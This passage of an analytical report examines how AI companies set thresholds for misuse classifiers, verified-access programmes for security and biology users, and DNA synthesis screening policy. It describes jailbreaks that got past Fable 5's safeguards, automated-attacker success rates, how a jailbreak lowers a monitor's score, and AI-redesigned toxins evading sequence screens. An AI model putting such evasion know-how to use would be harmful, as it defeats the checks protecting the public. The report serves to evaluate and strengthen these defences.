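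Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours and made these flags visible. In its apology, which Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic called the hidden version "the wrong tradeoff" and explained that it had chosen a hidden safeguard because it could be narrower. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so a visible one has to cover more ground and will flag more harmless requests.

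Zvi argues that the narrowness didn't help, because every user with a strange-looking answer could suspect sabotage. If doubt about an answer does a hundredth as much damage as a block, doubt about 3% of requests does as much damage as blocking 0.03% of them. Zvi would accept ten times as many flags in exchange for making them visible. That seems right for a company whose customers build products on its answers, although visible flags give attackers more information.

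### Cheaper responses justify lower thresholds

A monitor's flag doesn't have to lead to a refusal. Suppose that a response costs *c* when the user is harmless and prevents a share *e* of the harm when the user is dangerous. At a probability *p* of danger, it is better than doing nothing if *p* × *e* × C_FN exceeds (1 − *p*) × *c*, which gives

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *e* × C_FN).

This is the break-even rule again, with an allowance for responses that only partly work. For a stronger response, the company should compare the extra cost with the extra protection. Moving from response 1 to response 2 is worthwhile if

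*p* > (*c*₂ − *c*₁) / ((*c*₂ − *c*₁) + (*e*₂ − *e*₁) × C_FN).

Here are the resulting thresholds for four responses, with invented costs and effects:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Share of harm prevented | Use above this probability if a miss costs $1,000 | Use above this probability if a miss costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback to a weaker model | $0.20 | 80% | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 4 million |
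| Refusal | $1 | 90% | 0.8% | 1 in 125,000 |
| Refusal and human review | $10 | 95% | 15% | 1 in 5,600 |
| Suspension of the account during review | $500 | 99% | 92% | 1.2% |

One monitor can therefore use four thresholds on the same score. If refusal were the only option, the company should act on the 1,000-dollar harm at a probability of about 1 in 900. With a fallback, it should act at 1 in 4,000, so it can respond to many more suspicious requests without hurting harmless users as much. The right response to a given level of suspicion also depends on how severe the harm is. At a probability of 2%, the company refuses a suspected fraudster's request, but it suspends the account of someone who may be planning a million-dollar harm until a person has reviewed it.

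The harms in the table vary between users. Holding an answer for an hour while someone reviews it hardly matters to a student, but it could do serious harm to a security team in the middle of an attack. The same flag is also more disruptive in Anthropic's API than in its apps, because API developers get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback themselves.

Falling back to a weaker model works only if dangerous requests need the stronger model more than harmless ones do. If the weaker model were almost as good at everything, the switch wouldn't bother harmless users, but it wouldn't prevent misuse either. Anthropic therefore varies the response by subject. Dual-use biology requests to Opus 5.5 fall back to Opus 5. Opus 5 has no biology fallback because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to significant risk. Both models refuse outright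 when someone tries to extract a model's internal reasoning, which could help them copy its abilities.

Anthropic also charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. The charge makes retries more expensive, but harmless users pay it too. Anthropic limits it to requests involving biology, frontier AI development and the extraction of reasoning, where it says its false positive rates are lowest. Other requests blocked at that stage are free. This limit is sensible, but biologists may disagree because Anthropic deliberately blocks many of their legitimate requests.

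How much a fallback hurts a user also depends on what the user would otherwise have had. Zvi estimates that Fable 5's classifiers fired on roughly 5% of ordinary queries at launch, and defends them by arguing that the realistic alternative was the weaker model for every query. This is a good argument for releasing Fable 5 with broad classifiers rather than not at all, but it doesn't show that the threshold was right, because the company could have released the model with a different one. Zvi also wants the share of ordinary queries that trigger the classifiers to fall to 1% and then to 0.1%.

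### Verified access

A company that knows who is asking can treat the same words differently. The odds that a request is dangerous are

odds before reading it × how much more common such a request is among dangerous users than among harmless ones.

Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is dangerous, and that attackers are 1,000 times as likely as ordinary users to ask a certain question about malware. Someone who asks it has about a 1% chance of being an attacker. Now suppose that among verified security professionals only 1 request in a million is dangerous, and that attackers are only twice as likely as these professionals to ask the question, because the professionals ask such things every day. The chance falls to 1 in 500,000. The lower base rate reduces it by a factor of 10, and having a job that explains the question reduces it by a factor of 500. Even a group no more trustworthy than the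 public would therefore deserve a more permissive monitor for its own kind of work.

Anthropic applies this idea to one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5.1 is identical to Fable 5.1 except for its safeguards, which are more permissive for vetted users. Security teams can get them through the Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

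| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking of vulnerabilities | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, development of exploits and attack tools | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

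Individuals show a government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team applicants need evidence of real work, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access.

Some requests stay blocked in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. An email from Anthropic to a member, published by Fintable (2026), adds ransomware development to the list. Verification gives little reason to allow these requests, because almost no legitimate job requires them. Members still get false alarms on permitted work. The email offers a form for reporting them, and staff then review the specific block.

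Anthropic developed the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. It gives verified organisations access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards designed for professional research and development. The program covers an organisation's internal research, and the safeguards for other subjects stay in place.

OpenAI's scheme for biologists, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is narrower. It is open to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI reviews their biosafety, security and intended use. Members get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but anything associated with making weapons remains blocked. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. It also runs Trusted Access for Cyber, and in April 2026 it restricted a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber,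 to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026). Liu, who enrolled in OpenAI's cyber programme and then applied to Anthropic's, describes the two as similar (*Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*).

### Objections to verified access

Verification favours large and established organisations. A small penetration-testing firm without a recognised credential can qualify for Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year, employs at least two certified testers and can document recent work. A biologist whose institution has no contract with OpenAI can't join its programme. Small laboratories are harder to check, but these rules are not evidence that they are more dangerous.

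Foreign users have had more trouble getting access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that about 200 organisations had access to Mythos in June, with the new ones spread over 15 countries. But Anthropic at first released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that on June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time.

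Delay can also exclude people, though it doesn't always. AppSec Santa describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. The wait for Red Team Access is now more than two weeks, too long for a team that needs the access to respond to a current threat.

Stolen credentials are a more serious problem for the theory. A thief who takes over a verified account is dangerous, but the monitor treats the thief's requests as especially safe. Defense Access therefore requires multi-factor authentication and new access keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key is useful. From December 15, 2026, it will no longer allow long-lived keys. These rules make theft less likely, but the company still has to look for sudden changes in an account's requests.

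Insiders already have the right credentials. If each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance that at least one person will do so is 0.25% for a team of 25, 0.75% for a team of 75, and 63% for a company that gives access to 10,000 employees. For this reason, the user limits in the two higher tiers and the background check requirement make sense.

Verification can also attract the people it is meant to keep out. Suppose 100 of a model's 10 million users are dangerous, or 1 in 100,000. If a single attacker gets into a verified-access programme with 10,000 members, 1 member in 10,000 is dangerous, which is ten times the rate among the public. The programme's rate is lower than the public's only if the expected number of attackers in it is below 0.1. Identity checks may achieve that against ordinary criminals, but a state can pass them by setting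 up a real company with real employees.

The companies have done more to address privacy than any other objection. Members of Anthropic's cyber programme generally have to let the company retain their data, which is awkward for anyone who handles clients' secrets. Anthropic is introducing a system in which customers keep the data on their own cloud infrastructure and, by default, do any human review themselves. This protects confidential work and moves some of the review work to the customer. The system is a weak defence if the customer is the attacker, so the automated monitoring has to work without the customer's cooperation.

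### Does blocking defenders increase the risk?

Some of the people a monitor stops would have made everyone safer. If a company can't use a strong model to find holes in its software, the holes stay open until someone else finds them. The break-even rule can include this lost protection. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests to look for vulnerabilities comes from an attacker, the rest come from defenders, and each answer to an attacker causes $100,000 of damage. Answering every request is worthwhile if the average answer to a defender prevents more than about $100 of damage.

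Anthropic itself makes the defenders' argument in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, which says that Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Mythos so that they could fix vulnerabilities before attackers had similar models. The argument is strongest when attackers will soon have a comparable model anyway, because defenders can't recover the time they lose to blocking. It is weaker where defenders are slow to install fixes, because an attacker can exploit a newly found vulnerability the same day.

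Anthropic compromised on Fable 5.1 by letting everyone search for vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. Opinions about what is too dangerous to allow can change quickly. Only a few months earlier, the government's concerns about Fable 5 had followed a report that Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards and used it to identify vulnerabilities. Defenders also often need a working exploit to show that a flaw is real and urgent, and Defense Access exists partly to meet that need.

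The case for open access is weaker in biology, but not negligible. Software companies can sometimes release a fix within days, whereas a vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and given to people, all while a pathogen can spread. Most biological research also has nothing to do with defending against an attack, so its benefits, though large, don't offset the risk of one. But a monitor that blocks work on outbreak detection or vaccines does weaken the defence.

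The dispute is partly about how quickly and widely defenders can get verified access. If most can get it within two days, a strict threshold for the public weakens defence only a little, and it mainly hurts people who can't prove who they are. If only 200 organisations have access, the same threshold leaves the defenders of most of the world's software with weaker tools. So the defenders' argument supports verifying people quickly and widely more than it supports relaxing the threshold for everyone, at least for requests that could help with a catastrophic attack.

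## How do DNA synthesis companies decide which orders to stop?

DNA synthesis companies check both the order and the customer. If an order resembles a known hazard, an expert reviews it, and the supplier ships it only if the customer has a believable reason to want it. With a good tool, fewer than 1 in 100 sequences need expert review, which is few enough that a supplier can use a very sensitive screen. But an attacker can take the same order to a supplier with a worse screen or none.

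### From sequence to decision

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the screening of DNA orders to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. By the mid-2000s, private developers had written screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily. The US government's first guidance, in 2010, recommended customer screening, sequence screening and follow-up screening, according to IFP's think-tank report *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*. Suppliers still screen orders in much the same way.

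Screening software searches a database for the known sequences closest to the order. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the main industry body, share a database of pathogens and toxins drawn from US, international and other national control lists. *Safety by design* explains that members also translate each order into the proteins it could encode, because different stretches of DNA can produce the same protein.

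If the closest match belongs to a harmful pathogen, the order goes to the company's bioinformatics experts. They decide whether the match indicates a real danger, since a dangerous microbe also has many ordinary genes that could not make another organism dangerous. *CRC-Screen* (2026) adds that suppliers sometimes ask the customer for a further statement about the order. The US health department's guidance, ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, recommends that suppliers verify that everyone who will receive a sequence of concern is legitimate, and that everyone involved keep records of the transfer.

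As in an AI company's cascade, the reviewers see only what the software flags. The customer check can make up for the software's misses only if the supplier looks closely at every customer, not just those whose orders were flagged.

Suppliers have a large advantage over AI companies because they have more time to decide. Chatbot users expect an answer within seconds, but DNA takes days to make and ship, so a person can settle a doubtful case before the customer receives anything.

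### The settings that act as thresholds

How strict a DNA screen is depends on the shortest sequence it checks, how it measures similarity, and which organisms are on its list, so it rarely has a single numerical threshold.

The length of the stretches that suppliers check matters because biologists can join short pieces of DNA into longer ones. The 2024 US framework asked suppliers to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), according to the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins, and the policy that replaced it in November 2026 lowers the minimum to 50. Shorter stretches bring more false alarms because related organisms share many sequences, and a shorter stretch of a pathogen's DNA is more likely to also appear in a harmless relative. Unrelated organisms will hardly ever share a sequence of 50 nucleotides by chance, since there are about 10³⁰ possible ones.

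The 2024 framework judged similarity by a "best match" rule. A sequence counted as a concern if its closest match was a regulated pathogen or toxin, unless an unregulated organism had the identical sequence. Because the rule looks for the closest match instead of setting a fixed percentage, it avoids flagging many harmless relatives, but the result depends on how complete the database is. *Beyond sequence similarity* points out that the rule also flags benign sequences simply because they come from a regulated organism, and that it can miss a hazard that doesn't look much like anything on the list.

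The choice of list can matter as much as either of the other two choices. When Baum and colleagues tested their system, SecureDNA, on real orders, 0.85% of sequences matched a controlled organism or a virus that infects humans. More than half of those matches were to viruses that no regulation covers, which SecureDNA includes because several suppliers asked for alerts about them. Removing these viruses from the list would have reduced the share of sequences that matched to about 0.4%, with no change to the matching software.

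Regulations leave some of this open to interpretation, so two suppliers can both follow the guidance in good faith and still stop different orders. In *A Sensitivity Study for Interpreting Nucleic Acid Sequence Screening*, Gemler, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how much interpretation matters. They sorted 141,651 synthetic sequences into risk levels, from regulated to harmless, and then varied the software's settings to see how the share of sequences at each level changed.

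Suppliers can also use the list to account for how severe the harm could be. A toxin can kill people exposed to it but can't spread from person to person, whereas a pandemic virus can. A supplier that treats every listed sequence alike applies one standard to harms that may differ by a factor of thousands. It could instead review a borderline toxin match at normal speed and refuse anything close to a pandemic virus until it has verified the laboratory. SecureDNA partly does this by separating alerts from denials.

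### How often harmless orders get flagged

Baum and colleagues screened more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had made for real customers. The results were:

| Result | Share of sequences |
|---|---|
| No match to any hazard | 96% |
| Match also found in unregulated sequences, so not flagged | 2.6% |
| Match to a sequence in common laboratory use | 0.45% |
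| Match to an unregulated virus that can infect humans | 0.46% |
| Match to a benign sequence from a regulated microbe | 0.13% |
| Other matches to a controlled organism or human virus | about 0.26% |

An earlier version of the paper by Baum and colleagues estimated that SecureDNA would at first deny fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide. It also reported no random false alarms, because every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. This definition of a false alarm is narrow, similar to Anthropic's, because it doesn't count denials of legitimate orders for dangerous sequences.

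Under the broader definition, almost every denial will be a false alarm. With one real attempt a year among 36,500 denials, precision would be about 0.003%. But if each denial takes $500 of staff time to resolve, the world would spend only about $18 million a year, which is worthwhile if it lowers the annual chance of a trillion-dollar pandemic by at least 1 in 55,000. A chatbot monitor with the same precision would be impractical because chatbots handle far more requests.

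Delay may be the bigger problem, especially during an outbreak. Baum and colleagues' solution is to certify laboratories in advance for the organisms they already have approval to work with. A certified laboratory can then get DNA from those organisms without waiting for a review, but screening still flags its orders for other pathogens. This is another form of verified access, with permission tied to specific organisms.

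*Safety by design*, which predates some recent improvements, says that existing screening tools send benign sequences to manual review too often, and calls this a major challenge. If a supplier handles 10,000 sequences a day, a tool that flags 0.85% of them creates 85 reviews a day, and one that flags 5% creates 500. Reviews on that scale can cost more than the supplier earns on its cheaper orders, which gives it a reason to loosen the tool's settings or skip screening.

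### Do the tools agree?

SecureDNA searches an order for short stretches of DNA that match a hazard or a predicted working variant of one, and it keeps the order private. The Common Mechanism, an open-source tool from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), relies more on finding the known sequences most closely related to the order. A supplier can run it on its own computers and inspect how it reaches a result. Because the two tools work differently, they should miss somewhat different orders, so one may catch an order that the other misses.

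NIST, the US standards agency, sent a blinded test set to the developers of several screening tools. According to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, every tool had recall above 95% and accuracy above 97%. In most disagreements, one tool differed from the rest because its developers defined a sequence of concern differently or its algorithm worked differently.

In *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, four screening systems gave the same answer on just over 80% of 1.1 million test sequences, which is less agreement than NIST found. The two results are consistent because the larger set contained many uncontrolled relatives of controlled pathogens, which are the hardest sequences to classify. Experts then wrote a rubric to settle many of the disputed cases, covering viruses with pandemic potential, controlled toxins and key classes of low-risk genes. Until the tools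 share a definition, part of any tool's measured miss rate will reflect disagreement about what it should have flagged.

Both tests used mostly natural sequences. A recall above 95% on those says little about an attacker who has changed the sequence.

### Proteins redesigned by AI

In October 2025, a team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft showed in *Science* that AI design tools could redesign toxic proteins to escape detection while keeping their structure and potentially their function. Horvitz describes the question they tested in Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*.

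Researchers used openly available AI tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 legally controlled proteins. They ran the sequences through four screening tools and made none of the proteins in a laboratory. The screening tools often recognised the natural versions but missed many of the redesigned ones. One flagged only about 23%, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. The researchers reported this to the developers before publishing, and most issued updates, which raised average detection to 72%.

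The 28% miss rate counts every variant equally, including the many that probably wouldn't work and so would do no damage if a supplier shipped them. The miss rate on variants that still function matters more and could be far lower, but nobody can measure it directly without making dangerous proteins. A later laboratory study used harmless proteins as stand-ins. Its results suggest that the AI tools it tested may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and differ enough to escape an updated screen.

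In July 2026, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues retested the four updated tools on short fragments of the redesigned sequences (*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, 2026). Two tools did about as well on fragments of roughly 50 nucleotides as on whole sequences. A third missed many dangerous sequences, and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones. Newer versions of both did better.

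The third and fourth tools show the usual trade-off between misses and false alarms, but the paper's main measure doesn't separate the two. Wittmann and colleagues scored each tool with a correlation coefficient that is 1 when every label is right and about 0 when the labels are no better than chance. At 50 nucleotides, the tools scored between roughly 0.5 and 0.8. Both misses and false alarms lower the score, but a supplier worried about a pandemic would much rather have false alarms. The score also depends on the test set, in which 84% of the sequences were dangerous.

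The follow-up doesn't give an overall miss rate either, because it included only redesigned sequences that at least three of the four tools had already flagged at full length. It shows whether the tools keep catching what they caught before. It also tested only updated tools, so it doesn't show whether the 2025 update raised recall partly by accepting more false alarms, though the fourth tool's record makes that plausible.

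Wittmann and colleagues conclude that updated screening tools work against the AI design tools now in wide use, but would fail against future AI tools that could design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Suppliers would then need software that predicts what a sequence does. No such software is ready to deploy, and a 50-nucleotide piece may not contain enough information to make that prediction. Wittmann and colleagues expect that suppliers would also have to consider the rest of the order, other orders and the customer, just as AI companies have to look beyond single requests.

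### Why coverage matters more than the last percentage point

Suppose that suppliers with 80% of the market screen their orders with 99% recall, and the rest don't screen at all. If dangerous buyers choose suppliers at random, in proportion to market share, the proportion of dangerous orders that nobody detects is

1 − 80% × 99% = 20.8%.

Almost all of that comes from the suppliers that don't screen. Here is what happens if either number changes:

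| Share of the market that screens | Recall where suppliers screen | Dangerous orders undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 28% |
| 80% | 99% | 20.8% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 20.1% |
| 90% | 99% | 10.9% |
| 99% | 99% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 90% | 10% |

When suppliers with a fifth of the market don't screen orders, cutting the screeners' miss rate tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, barely changes the total number of dangerous orders that get through. Getting suppliers with another 10% of the market to screen nearly halves that number. A mediocre screen used by every supplier therefore stops more dangerous orders than an excellent one used by suppliers with only 80% of the market.

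Buyers who intend harm won't choose a supplier at random if they can avoid it. If half of them seek out a supplier that doesn't screen, about 60% of dangerous orders go undetected. If all of them do, screening by other suppliers stops none of these orders. Even a buyer who knows nothing about the suppliers can try again after a refusal. If suppliers don't communicate with each other, a buyer who makes five independent random choices has about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. Reports of refused orders can give the authorities evidence of these retries, which is one reason to have reporting rules.

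The 80% in this example matches Baum and colleagues' estimate of the consortium's share of world synthesis by volume. There are many small suppliers, so the share of companies that screen could be much lower, and that share determines how likely a buyer who picks a company from a list at random is to be screened.

Belonging to the consortium doesn't guarantee high recall either. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* cites a red-team test in which 36 of 38 suppliers, including 12 of 13 consortium members, shipped material that screening should have stopped. The tools' recall above 95% in NIST's test therefore reflects how the software performs under good conditions, and companies using it can do far worse.

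Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), who fund work on DNA synthesis screening, set two targets in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. If the 90% refers to the companies that screen, then even if both targets were only just met, a dangerous order sent to a random company would get through about 28% of the time.

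Their plan also calls for "strategic ambiguity": policies and disclosures shouldn't let an attacker work out which suppliers are likely to let an order through. By the figures above, this helps a great deal, because it keeps attackers choosing suppliers almost at random. The drawback is that a supplier can't look up which tool is weakest and avoid it, because Wittmann and colleagues don't name the tools behind their results.

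### The rules in late 2026

In 2024 no country required suppliers to screen orders before filling them, according to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*. The United States has since moved furthest, with a national policy that the White House issued on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, check every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a NIST-verified screener, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

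It also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. A new machine must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The main change from the 2024 framework is outside verification of screening. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the old system relied mostly on suppliers to attest to their own compliance, but NIST will now set standards and verify screeners against them. NIST will also run red-team tests. Given the result with the 38 suppliers, this may be the most valuable part of the policy.

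Experts interviewed for *Science* welcomed the policy but pointed out several gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026). Kevin Esvelt of MIT noted that it leaves out sequences shorter than 50 nucleotides and researchers without federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried about the many benchtop machines already in use, which the policy encourages, but does not require, manufacturers to buy back or replace. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have enough money for the job.

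The gap in coverage is the most serious of these, for the reason in the table above. A supplier with both federal and private customers may screen everyone to avoid running two systems, but one with only private customers has little reason to screen. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier, and bills in both chambers would move toward that. In an open letter published by GEN in June 2026, researchers, security experts and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening.

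Elsewhere the rules are weaker or unfinished. Britain's October 2024 guidance relies on suppliers to screen voluntarily. The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to ARI (2026), a US campaign group, but the law won't bind suppliers unless the EU adopts it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects access to the American market to spread screening abroad more effectively than diplomacy would, because foreign suppliers want American customers. That seems likely for large suppliers, but small ones that never sell to the United States wouldn't face that pressure. An international standard, ISO 20688-2:2024, also includes provisions on sequence screening, according to *A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening*.

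These rules specify which sequences to check, how short a piece to check and what to do after a match, but none is known to require a particular detection rate. NTI and CITI Program both describe the US policy without mentioning a minimum detection rate. NIST could still set one when it writes its standards. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a bill that would direct NIST to develop technical standards for screening accuracy.

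If NIST chooses a pass mark, it will need enough independent test sequences to support it. A 1% miss rate requires about 300, which are easy to find among natural sequences but much harder among redesigned ones, because thousands of variants may come from a few design methods. NIST should also set separate pass marks for toxins and pandemic viruses, since an overall rate can hide misses of the most dangerous sequences.

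## How has Anthropic set its thresholds as its models became more capable?

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked far more requests than it had for any earlier model. Over the following months, it allowed more of these requests in both cybersecurity and biology as its classifiers improved. Anthropic mostly described these choices by listing the kinds of requests it blocks. It published one miss rate, below 1%, but only for a single attack technique that it considered almost harmless.

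### The safety margin

Anthropic wants its cybersecurity classifiers to block clearly harmful requests and many ambiguous ones. It also has them block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, because classifiers make most of their mistakes near the boundary between what they block and what they allow. According to Anthropic, this margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In the month before the launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards.

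Under the break-even rule, the margin should be wide when a miss is far worse than a false alarm. But Anthropic describes the width only by comparison with earlier models. It doesn't give the probability of harm at which a classifier starts to block, so outsiders can't work out how many false alarms the company would accept to prevent one miss.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a clearly harmful request would normally score 9 out of 10, and a jailbreak lowers its score to 7 by making it look more innocent. A classifier with a threshold of 8 would let it through, but one with a threshold of 5 would still block it. The same jailbreak would get a milder request past the stricter classifier by lowering its score from 6 to 4. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, because it lets through only requests in the margin and not the clearly harmful ones.

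How well a wide margin protects against a jailbreak depends on how much the jailbreak lowers the monitor's score. A wide margin reduces the number of jailbreaks that succeed, but it does much less against the most effective ones. If a jailbreak can make a harmful request look entirely ordinary, no margin short of blocking everything will help.

### Four categories of cybersecurity requests

In July, Anthropic published the list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block. It has four categories:

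| Category | Examples | Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, data theft, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block everything until it can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as part of the safety margin |
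| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to attacks | Allow everything, so that any block is probably a false positive |

The categories depend mainly on whether a skill helps attackers more than defenders. Professionals do high-risk dual-use work every day, and they differ from criminals in who they are and whether they have permission. A classifier usually can't detect either, so Anthropic blocks this work for the public and offers access to verified users.

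Whether Anthropic wants to block a search for vulnerabilities depends on uplift, or how much Fable 5 adds to what other models can do. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that many available models could also find, so that someone can fix them, but wants to block searches for flaws that only Fable 5 could find. A missed search does almost no harm when the attacker could get the same answer elsewhere. This rule is hard to apply because the classifier has to judge how difficult a flaw is to find while the search is still going on. Which searches should be blocked also changes whenever another company releases a better model.

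The categories are a much weaker guide to how severe the harm could be. Defacing a website and sabotaging a water supply are both prohibited, although the first is a nuisance and the second could kill people. The expected-cost rule would give them different thresholds. Treating them alike does little damage because few legitimate users need help with either, but readers can't tell from the list how many misses Anthropic would tolerate for each.

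### The June launch

Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 that it prioritized the robustness and coverage of its classifiers so that it could launch sooner, and planned to improve their precision afterwards. It chose a point far to the right on the ROC curve, accepting more false positives to miss less misuse, and hoped to get a better curve later.

Anthropic did so because the model was much better at hacking. In one test, models try to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Without the new safeguards, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of attempts and the model behind Fable 5 in 88.4%.

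Anthropic also tested the safeguards with an automated attacker that had up to 400 turns to get a protected model to complete a short hacking task. The attacker succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. So Anthropic had been willing to sell models whose safeguards failed in most of these tests, and became far stricter when the underlying model became more dangerous. The roughly tenfold rise in successful exploits happens to match the fall in successful attacks, but neither number measures the chance that a real attack succeeds.

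The same reasoning also led Anthropic to give Sonnet 5 weaker safeguards, similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8, because it is much less capable at hacking than Mythos 5.

The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 undisguised attempts on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building an exploit. That is a miss rate of 0.7%. On average the flag came after 27 turns, so the model had already done some of the work. The attempts also covered only 41 vulnerabilities, so the true miss rate is less certain than if each attempt had targeted a different one.

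Skilled attackers did better. Within a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long one. The institute warned that the results were interim and that the time taken was not a fair measure of the safeguards' strength.

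Participants in a public bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took on the order of 1,000 hours. If a serious campaign takes 30 hours, as assumed earlier, that is about 33 campaigns, enough to support a miss rate for universal jailbreaks below roughly 9%. This estimate is optimistic because participants attacked a similar set of safeguards on Opus 4.8 and couldn't automate their attacks as fully as a real attacker could.

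As a kind of target, Anthropic expected its cybersecurity safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. This resembles the delay model of Clymer and colleagues more than a miss rate, and it makes sense if the company can notice an attack and respond within those days. To help with that, Anthropic began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days. The institute's results suggest that the safeguards came closer to this target for long attacks than for single answers. That priority is reasonable in hacking, where one answer seldom completes an attack, but it would be a poor one for a subject where a single answer could be enough.

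### Why Anthropic blocked nearly all biology

Anthropic was even stricter in biology. Its recent frontier models already had classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, and it added much broader ones for Fable 5 that blocked almost every biology question.

The decision depended on two capability thresholds. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic treated the model behind Fable 5 as having reached CB-1. It concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, but found this much less clear than for earlier models.

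One reason for the doubt was an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease. Small teams of biologists and AI specialists used the model for 16 hours. Two of the three teams without specialists in plant disease outperformed all three teams that had them, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six teams provide only weak evidence about expertise in general, and designing a plan is not the same as carrying it out in a laboratory. But it would have been rash to assume that the model couldn't give an attacker similar help.

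So Anthropic blocked almost everything before it had proof that the model had crossed the second threshold. This fits the earlier argument about irreversibility, since the company could loosen an overcautious classifier but couldn't undo an attack. Anthropic also acknowledged a risk that no classifier threshold can reduce. A determined, sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting access to the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing it.

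Even so, the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, close to Zvi's rough estimate for ordinary queries. Safeguards that rarely trigger on average can still make a model useless for one profession, as the earlier example of biologists showed.

### The export-control episode

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Amazon researchers had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards and had used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

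The government's letter didn't explain its concern in detail. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company understood that officials believed they had learned of a jailbreak, but it had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It also argued that probably no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so nearly all new releases would stop if every company had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak.

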